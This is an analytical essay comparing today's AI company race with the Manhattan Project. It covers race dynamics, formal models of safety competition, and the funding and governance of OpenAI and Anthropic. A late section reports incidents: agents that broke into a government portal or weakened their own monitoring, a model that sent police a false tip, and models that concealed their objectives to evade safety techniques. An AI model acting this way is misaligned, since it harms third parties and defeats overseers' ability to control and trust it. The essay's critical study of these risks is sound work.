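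The AI companies' rivals, on the other hand, are real and visible. Nobody in Chicago could test a German reactor, but anyone can use a Chinese model, and engineers can download and inspect many of them. Belfield's warning about an imaginary opponent therefore hardly applies to a company that says it has competitors. It still applies to claims about a secret government project or a hidden breakthrough, and to guesses about what a visible competitor wants. Governments today are better placed to check such claims than Bush was when he searched for power stations. Belfield suggests watching for scientists who suddenly stop publishing, tracking large concentrations of computing power and following state spending.

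### Rivals that the race creates

A race can also create the rival used to justify it. Walker argues that it is hard to imagine the United States spending so much on a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. Heisenberg likewise kept his funding by pointing to the Americans. Belfield adds that after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, the Soviets assumed the Americans would cheat. They built the largest germ-warfare programme in history, although President Nixon had closed the American one.

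AI founders similarly faced real rivals, but those rivals often existed because another founder had tried to get there first. Hassabis's hope for a single project helped provoke the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

The danger is greater between states. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which raised the possibility that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI would move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before its advantage became permanent. Amodei sees a lead as time for safety work, but Beijing could see it as a reason to act before it is too late. Nobody has shown that American talk of winning has made China build faster, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build large models anyway.

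A rival is still a threat even if the race created it, as the Soviet bomb was to the United States by 1949, although the Manhattan Project had helped bring it about. But a group that has not yet joined a race cannot justify joining by pointing to competitors that would exist only because it joined. It should also recognize that earlier entrants created part of the existing rivalry by reasoning the same way.

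## Whether it would be built anyway, and whether joining speeds it up

Joining a race to build a dangerous technology is justified only if there is a real rival, somebody would probably build the technology anyway, and the newcomer doesn't add more danger than it removes. The last two conditions depend on what would have happened if the newcomer had stayed out, which nobody can observe. The early history of the bomb offers some evidence, because for two years the American government hardly joined the race.

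### The slow committee, 1939–41

The Uranium Committee first met in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and the government made its first payment, of $6,000, in February 1940. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a US Department of Energy history, quotes Enrico Fermi's 1939 view that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In June 1940 Vannevar Bush took over the committee as head of a new defence research body. For security reasons he barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which excluded the refugees who had raised the alarm.

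Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence complained that the work was too slow. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, then for a second one, and neither gave him a reason to start building. Compton's group still discussed only a bomb that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would not work, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Ord writes that the Americans overlooked a uranium bomb using fast neutrons for two years, until the British told them about it.

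Mark Oliphant's visit that summer is the best-known turning point. Physics Today's *Marcus Laurence Elwin Mark Oliphant* reports that the British report had stayed in a safe because the United States was "not at war", and that most of the physicists Oliphant met, though not Lawrence, thought atomic bombs improbable. Robert Oppenheimer attended Oliphant and Lawrence's meeting at Berkeley and later called Oliphant's visit an indiscretion. Holden (2018), in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, agrees that Oliphant broke the secrecy rules, but argues that he did so to get the two countries working together. After the war, Leo Szilard joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

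The British findings had also reached Bush and James Conant through their London office, which sent them a draft of the report in July, days after the second disappointing review. On 9 October Bush took the findings to Roosevelt without waiting for a third review. The president told him to move quickly, but not to go beyond research and development without permission. The third review broadly confirmed the British conclusions in November, a month before Pearl Harbor. So the British calculations probably mattered more than Oliphant did, although he helped win over the scientists whose support Bush needed.

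Wellerstein also gives most of the credit to the British. He doubts that the United States would have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945 if the work had stayed where the Uranium Committee left it. Government spending rose more than a hundredfold after September 1942. Ord thinks some individuals may have changed the date of the first bomb by up to a year or more. His list includes Briggs and, in the early period, Bush, who both slowed the work. He admits the list is subjective and favours people whose influence is easy to see.

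During the war, then, it was not true that somebody would build the bomb anyway. Germany gave up, Britain decided to go ahead but lacked the resources, and the United States might well have started too late.

### Whether the scientists brought the bomb forward by a decade

Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, estimates that the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He argues that spending 0.4% of GDP on a bomb would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He adds that the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because it had spied on the American project.

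One reason to doubt so long a delay is that the idea was widely understood among physicists. After the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian David Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal to work out in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Holloway stresses that physicists in several countries were following the same line of research before the Americans committed themselves.

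Few governments were willing to pay for a bomb. Ord compares their position to an auction in which every bidder must pay but only the winner gets the prize. Until Hiroshima, no government knew how much a bomb would cost or whether one was possible, so each had good reason to hold back.

The American bomb sped up the Soviet programme. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014), the programme had about twenty physicists during the war. Holloway says that in May 1945 its leaders asked Stalin for only about 400 more people. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, though the country had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved. The museum's history puts the time saved by spying at six months to two years, so without the spies a Soviet bomb might have come in 1950 or 1951 instead of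 1949. But without an American bomb, there would also have been no attack on Hiroshima and so no crash programme.

The date would then have depended on when some government decided to pay for a bomb in peacetime. The Cold War might have given one a motive by 1947 or 1948, and the Soviet crash programme took four years. Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947 and tested it in 1952, with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. These dates suggest that the first bomb would have come in the early 1950s, five to eight years later than it did. Belfield's figure of a decade is possible but at the high end.

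The difference matters to Belfield's argument because he wonders whether countries could have agreed on controls if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. On this estimate, it might have come shortly before or after his death. In either case, several years of acceleration is a large downside to weigh against protection from a German bomb that never existed. The American work also helped its rivals. Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that a project was under way when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals, and Ord thinks signs of the American effort slightly sped up the German one.

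### Each founder added a company

The AI founders also believed that somebody else would build the technology, and they were usually thinking of one another. Each founder wanted AI to be in better hands, and each new company added a competitor. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 because they feared Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Dario Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders. Musk, who had fallen out with Altman, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence.

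A new laboratory adds few researchers to the field at first. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that about fourteen people followed Amodei out of OpenAI, and they were already working on AI. But a second company can raise money and buy computers that the first would not have had, and each company then has a competitor to keep up with.

The number of competitors could also have fallen in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman and offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic. He refused both. Dubach takes his willingness to give these up as evidence that he was sincere about safety. Dubach may well be right, but the refusal also kept the two companies as separate competitors.

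### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT set off

The best evidence that careful people sped up AI comes from OpenAI before Anthropic's founders left, an episode the journalist Karen Hao describes in *Empire of AI* (2025). Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its language models larger as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to proceed more gradually. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. The model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

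Hao's account suggests that GPT-3 impressed other companies' researchers, but that it took ChatGPT to persuade most of their executives.

| Company | After GPT-3 (2020) | After ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its head of research asked for a single giant model; executives declined | Executives declared a "code red" and merged the company's AI laboratories |
| DeepMind | Gave more resources to language models | Became part of Google DeepMind, which built Gemini |
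| Meta | Researchers asked for computers; leaders showed little interest | Mark Zuckerberg committed the company's full resources |
| Large Chinese companies | Added language models to their existing research | Began, with investors, to pay for very large models |

Hao concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, put unlimited money into larger models until ChatGPT appeared. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without a clear idea of the product. On this evidence, the first companies to scale up could not assume that someone else was about to do it.

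The reply that others were close is largely right about the technology. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion a year later. At that rate of growth, a model the size of GPT-3 would have appeared in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3 did. This is a generous estimate of how close the others were, because GPT-2 helped start the trend. By late 2022 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude, but neither had released its model to the general public.

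OpenAI was probably less than a year ahead in building the models, but it may have brought the rush of investment forward by much more. Nobody knows how long Google would have kept LaMDA to itself. Executives already had the knowledge, and ChatGPT showed them that the expense was worthwhile, somewhat as Hiroshima did for Stalin. The effect was partly accidental, since OpenAI's leaders did not expect ChatGPT to become so popular.

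OpenAI lost its lead, and its researchers had made that lead harder to keep. In January 2020 Amodei's group published its scaling laws, which any company trying to catch up could use to decide how much to spend.

The claim that AI will come anyway is much stronger in 2026 than it was for Altman in 2015 or Amodei in 2019, because several companies on two continents would carry on if any one of them closed. A researcher who joins a laboratory now can fairly say that it would exist without them. But the claim is stronger partly because earlier founders relied on it when it was weaker.

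### Whether competitors copied Anthropic's safety rules

A new company can also make its competitors more careful. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to add specified safeguards as those abilities grew. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, as Amodei's "race to the top" would predict.

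The order of publication does not prove influence, however. Dubach suggests that some of the resemblance may come from similar large laboratories responding to similar pressure from regulators, and two facts support him. In May 2023, before any of the three policies existed, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide on training and release. Governments were also asking for such policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a few days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared.

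Better evidence of influence would be a competitor adopting a practice that Anthropic came up with and no government had requested, or former employees describing how Anthropic's example changed a decision. Amodei's stories about job candidates are of this type, but he is describing the success of his own strategy. Anthropic probably made its competitors act some months sooner on an idea that all three laboratories already shared. That would be a modest benefit, and nobody has measured how much a published framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

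Companies can also lead one another to lower their safety standards. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Dubach also cites a Time report that Anthropic replaced its main safety pledge with a nonbinding framework in early 2026.

Dubach proposes a useful test of the race to the top, which is whether safety practices spread faster than new capabilities. He thinks the evidence so far suggests they do not. The spread of GPT-3's methods supports this view, since companies on both sides of the Pacific had trained models of similar size within about a year.

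### What formal models predict about one more competitor

Economists and philosophers have also studied such races with formal models. One of the earliest papers, *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013), models *n* teams competing to build the first AI, which is so powerful that building it ends the race. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms everybody.

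A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a competitor's safe victory at 1 − *h*, where *h* measures hostility. When *h* is 1, the team considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe, and when *h* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each sets its safety at μ/(*nh*), capped at 1, in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but the cut harms the team only if it wins. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so cutting safety is less likely to harm it. If each team knows its own capability *c* but not the others', it sets its safety at *c*/(1 + *h*(*n* − 1)), again capped at 1.

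The table shows the chance of catastrophe that these formulas give when μ is 1 and *h* is one half.

| Number of teams | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each team knows its own capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% |

Each additional team usually raises the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. But if each team knows its own capability and hardly minds losing (*h* below about one seventh), moving from two teams to three reduces the risk slightly, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

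Every team in this model is equally hostile to the others, so none of them represents the careful newcomer Anthropic hoped to be. Such a company would have a low *h*, since a competitor's safe AI would please it almost as much as its own. If each team knows its own capability, a newcomer that chose complete safety would never win with the numbers in the table, so it would not make the winner's AI safer. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, it would win about one race in ten against two competitors that treated it as an ordinary third team. But those competitors would cut their safety to two-thirds in response, which would raise the risk from zero to about 30%. To have a better chance of winning, the newcomer would have to cut its safety too. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the model assumes safety always slows a team down and teams never learn from one another. If careful work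 also makes products more reliable, or if competitors copy it, the conclusion is weaker.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that investing in safety research can increase the danger, because it can encourage competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Hatz explains that their model combines the fears that drive an arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantages of a patent race.

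An advance in safety can increase the risk of disaster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% risk. Its system would carry a 10% risk if released now and 2% after another year of work, so the developer waits. Then somebody discovers a technique that halves the risk at every stage. The developer can now release the system immediately at a 5% risk, and will do so if it fears a competitor. The advance would then have raised the risk from 2% to 5%.

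Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used it to make its language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. These improvements helped make the models fit to sell, but they also helped start the rush that followed. A careful company that publishes its methods can't control whether competitors use them to make their models safer or to release them sooner.

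Stafford and his colleagues also found that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. This is a reason for a newcomer not to join the leaders at the frontier, but a weaker reason not to do research from some distance behind. Anthropic's founders originally wanted only to avoid being far behind, but the company now leads the field.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* is about states and uses a simpler model. They assume that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating, although people usually conclude from them that each state must race. Their reasons are that a state about to lose has a reason to attack first, and that the winner could lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

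The usual picture of a race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is closer to a trust dilemma, in which both sides would rather hold back together than win, and each races only because it fears that the other will. The remedy is evidence that the other side is holding back. Their argument fails if either government thinks it can win safely, since it would then prefer winning to mutual restraint.

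In a trust dilemma, the effect of another American company depends partly on how the Chinese government sees it. That government cannot easily tell whether a company intends to be careful or to win, and a new company makes the American effort bigger either way. The new company can help if it makes restraint easier to see, for example by letting outside inspectors check how much computation it uses. If it promises to keep democracies ahead, it gives China a reason to speed up, however careful its researchers are.

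## Who the builder is: a wartime state and companies with investors

The third premise of the "better us first" argument is that a newcomer to the race would handle the technology better than its rivals. Otherwise, its joining can't make the technology safer. The newcomer also has to stay careful through years of work that others pay for. The Manhattan Project depended on a government at war, while AI companies depend on customers and investors.

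### A secret budget and a one-dollar fee

The American government paid for the whole Manhattan Project. Roosevelt first drew on emergency funds that he controlled, and the War Department later hid the cost inside its ordinary requests to Congress. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about the plants. Stimson told him to leave the matter alone, and he did. Stimson, Bush and the army's chief of staff did not explain the project to the leaders of the House of Representatives until February 1944.

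Private companies built and ran the factories, but the government paid the costs and the companies had nothing to sell. The chemical firm DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, agreed to a fee of one dollar. Critics had called such firms "merchants of death" for their profits from the First World War, and DuPont wanted no profit or patents from this one. General Groves writes in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that the government paid the dollar soon after Japan surrendered, but auditors asked DuPont to return 33 cents because the contract had not run its full term.

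DuPont's terms were unusual. Tennessee Eastman, by contrast, which ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, received $22,500 a month plus a payment for each group of machines, but its fee did not depend on whether the bomb worked or whether America finished first.

A state project without investors can still become too expensive for its leaders to abandon. The Diff's *Longreads open thread 145* summarises an engineering history of the Manhattan Project by Brian Potter, who thinks the early pace came from fear of being second to Germany. Later, he thinks, officials also wanted to avoid having spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to the war. Documents support him. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and that a failure would bring "relentless investigation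 and criticism".

### How OpenAI and DeepMind found the money

OpenAI's founders first hoped to do without investors. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), Altman told Musk in November 2015 that the company would be a non-profit and that its bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk thought an ordinary corporation alongside a non-profit would probably work better.

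By early 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers. That July, Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had to "Have the best AI results each year". He wanted to expand its cluster from 600 chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million, and believed AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total. He expected the need for money to grow in step with results, and called funding the biggest thing outside the group's direct control. Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans. Greg Brockman replied that the non-profit should give way to a for-profit company in 2018, which should later become a "Government project". He put question marks for the date of that last step.

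OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to select those that made a for-profit company look necessary. They are still good evidence that OpenAI needed capital years before it had a popular product.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. The cap lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and its investors received ordinary shares.

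The non-profit board had the legal authority to dismiss a chief executive it distrusted, but it had already been unable to enforce such a decision. After it dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft, the main investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Their departure would have left the board with a nearly empty company, and Altman was back within five days.

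DeepMind avoided the search for investors by joining Google, which could fund its research with advertising revenue, but it gave up much of its independence in return. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking for a separate legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. Google later abandoned the pledge against military work, which fits the same pattern, in which promises made during a sale last only as long as the owner wants to keep them.

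### Anthropic's structure and accounts

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's difficulties from the inside and wrote safeguards into their own company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but Delaware law does not specify how much weight such a company must give to its public purpose, and only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over how it weighs that purpose against other interests.

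The founders therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a special class of shares lets the trustees elect a number of directors that grows over time. They can now choose a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The table shows who votes on what, mostly as described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

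| Shares | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and the founders | One vote each, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most questions put to shareholders |
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only |
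| Class N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Anthropic's structure protects the founders' judgement from investors better than it protects the public from the founders' mistakes. Outside investors cannot vote to make the company go faster, but it is less clear who could make the founders slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist.

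Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that its revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

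The more important figure for the "better us first" argument is the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and about 3% of one year's American GDP. The GDP share is roughly four times what the bomb had cost by August 1945, although Anthropic will spread the spending over about two decades. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history.

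### How the need for money creates speed

A company's finances can push it to hurry even if nobody in charge wants to. Training a frontier model takes a large and growing amount of capital. Anthropic's commitments are about 90 times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without money from the Gulf states. He admitted that investors who might join future rounds gain "some soft power" over a company. He proposed taking what money he could get without conditions and refusing any conditions the investors asked for. He was arguing for money from authoritarian governments while describing authoritarian AI as a reason for Anthropic to exist.

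Lenders, suppliers and shareholders provide capital because they expect revenue, and the bills for computers come due whether or not the models sell. Revenue depends on releasing models that compare well with competitors' models. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions and contract discounts cost the company another $600 million. A company that holds back a better model for further testing therefore loses revenue, especially if a competitor releases one in the meantime.

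Each release then puts pressure on the other companies. ChatGPT showed executives how much the technology could earn, and even Google, which did not need investors' money, hurried to protect its business. Competitors raise more capital and release better models, and the first company has to respond. The bomb project had no such cycle. The government paid in advance, and a secret weapon had no customers to lose to a competitor during an extra month of checking.

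Anthropic now expects AI to speed up the cycle. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and writes that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without this. According to Rijo, Anthropic also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI-driven progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. The company is raising money on the promise of achieving this process, although Amodei wants governments to pace it.

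### Tooze and Karpf on private interests

Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), an Arabic translation of his October column for the Financial Times, rejects the comparison with the bomb because AI has private origins. He calls the Manhattan Project a model of state industrial policy that opened an age of government-funded research in universities. AI, in contrast, he says, came from the technical and commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, and the race to AGI has since tied its dangers to Wall Street.

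He therefore thinks the analogy flatters the people now in charge. They are businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas the wartime project had scientists, soldiers and officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and called for pacing AI development, people immediately suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their market position.

Tooze is right about where the money comes from, but he also gives evidence that the contrast faded. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried hard to keep Washington on alert. The bomb began as a state project but later acquired a commercial lobby. A conflict of interest also doesn't make a warning false. In 2015, before either man had an AI product to protect,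 Altman told Musk that he feared AI.

The companies also borrow the prestige of the Manhattan Project, though that project answered to a president who could have ended it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says they ask for unconditional government support to reach AGI before China. In its view, this reasoning makes any restraint on the companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project.

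Amodei accepts part of this criticism. In his September essay he wrote that the pursuit of profit can set off a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and increase the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quotes the line with approval but uses it against him, on the grounds that Anthropic was winning that race. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic's shares were trading two months later.

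Karpf objects in more detail to Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators may become too close to a company if they depend on it for access and perhaps for pay, and could earn several times as much by joining its staff. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

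Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by asking for laws that would compel outside testing and let governments block risky training. Karpf could still say, as he did in September, that Amodei favours rules requiring what Anthropic already does. A rule that suits one company can also be good for everybody, so Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be better evidence.

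### What a company can offer that a secret project could not

The simplest defence of the commercial route is that revenue pays for safety research, which needs expensive models and people. Revenue can also give a company room to be careful. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive a delayed release. Customers also value reliable products, so some safety work pays for itself. But none of this shows how much of the revenue goes to safety, and revenue also funds the training of more capable models.

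The founders can also point to their own sacrifices, since each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of his or her stake. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million Class A shares each, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, so each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge removes most of their financial incentive, but not the incentive to gain influence.

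A company is also easier for outsiders to restrain than a secret army project was. Parents, authors and governments can sue it, and legislators can regulate it. Unhappy employees can resign and explain why, whereas secrecy laws bound people who left Los Alamos. Before selling shares, a company has to tell investors what could go wrong, while voters in 1944 received no comparable document about the bomb. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

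Each of these restraints is weaker than it appears. Lawsuits usually follow harm, which is too late for a catastrophe. OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back Altman after the board dismissed him. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

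State ownership did not solve the corresponding problem for the bomb. The scientists had no votes, no shares and no right to withhold their work from the state, and their advice on its use had little effect. A company that keeps its models on its own computers can set conditions on how customers use them. This gives AI companies a better claim to be responsible owners than the physicists had, provided governments let them keep that control.

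### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government has tested that condition. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages other contractors from dealing with it.

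Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

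This reasoning bears directly on the third premise. A responsible builder is better than another one partly because it can refuse dangerous uses, and the government has treated that power as a reason to avoid the builder. A wartime laboratory could not have had such a dispute with the government. Anthropic has kept its conditions, stayed in business and defended itself in open court, which is evidence that a private builder can maintain limits that government scientists could not.

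But the refusal applies only to Anthropic's models. Google sells DeepMind's AI to the American armed forces, so the Pentagon has another supplier, and one company's conditions will keep AI out of a particular use only if the other suppliers impose similar ones. Anthropic also lists nationalisation among the political risks of the dispute. If the government took over a frontier company, its founders, like the physicists in 1945, would have helped build, with good intentions, something that others controlled. In his 2017 plan, Brockman already expected OpenAI to end as a government project.

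### Whether the careful company has been safer

The best recent example of restraint is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Anthropic therefore had reason for caution, and it accepted a delay in selling the model widely.

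In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders about two months, which is useful for repairing software but does little about longer-lasting dangers.

OpenAI has published more about its failures. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring of them.

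Anthropic has had failures of the same type. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in a homicide investigation, and links to an earlier report that the company's models had hacked three organisations during tests. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them. It also says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives.

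Nobody can rank the companies by counting these cases, because a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will appear to have more, and the companies run different numbers of agents on different tasks. The cases do show that careful training has not given any of the companies reliable control over its agents.

Critics have also compiled lists of promises that the companies broke or weakened.

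| Company | What critics say | What the company or its staff have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei led early investors to believe it would not push the frontier, but it did so from March 2024 | Some employees say this was a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment |
| Anthropic | It lobbied to weaken California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047 | It proposed amendments, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
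| OpenAI | It promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, then starved and disbanded the team | Altman accepted that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" on safety |
| Google DeepMind | It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing safety information | Google said it was meeting its public commitments |

The complaint about the frontier matters most to Anthropic's original case. Its founders had said that safety research required models near the frontier, and investors such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz understood that it would not release models that advanced the frontier. It now competes to have the best model. Commercial success has moved the company towards behaviour its early supporters thought it would avoid, even if nobody made a binding promise.

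The only broad comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In July 2025 its expert panel gave Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C−, and Meta and xAI D. No company scored above D for its plans to keep superintelligent AI under control. The panel relied largely on published policies and the companies' own answers, which favours companies that write good policies. The comparison supports the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, but by a small margin and not on control of superintelligent AI, the danger its founders feared most.

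A newcomer that is only slightly safer than its rivals has little room for other mistakes. In the earlier example, the newcomer cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12% if it finished first. If it could cut that chance only to 18%, joining would lower the overall risk by half a percentage point, and any acceleration that added more than that to everyone's risk would make the world less safe.

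## What being first means when improvement is continuous

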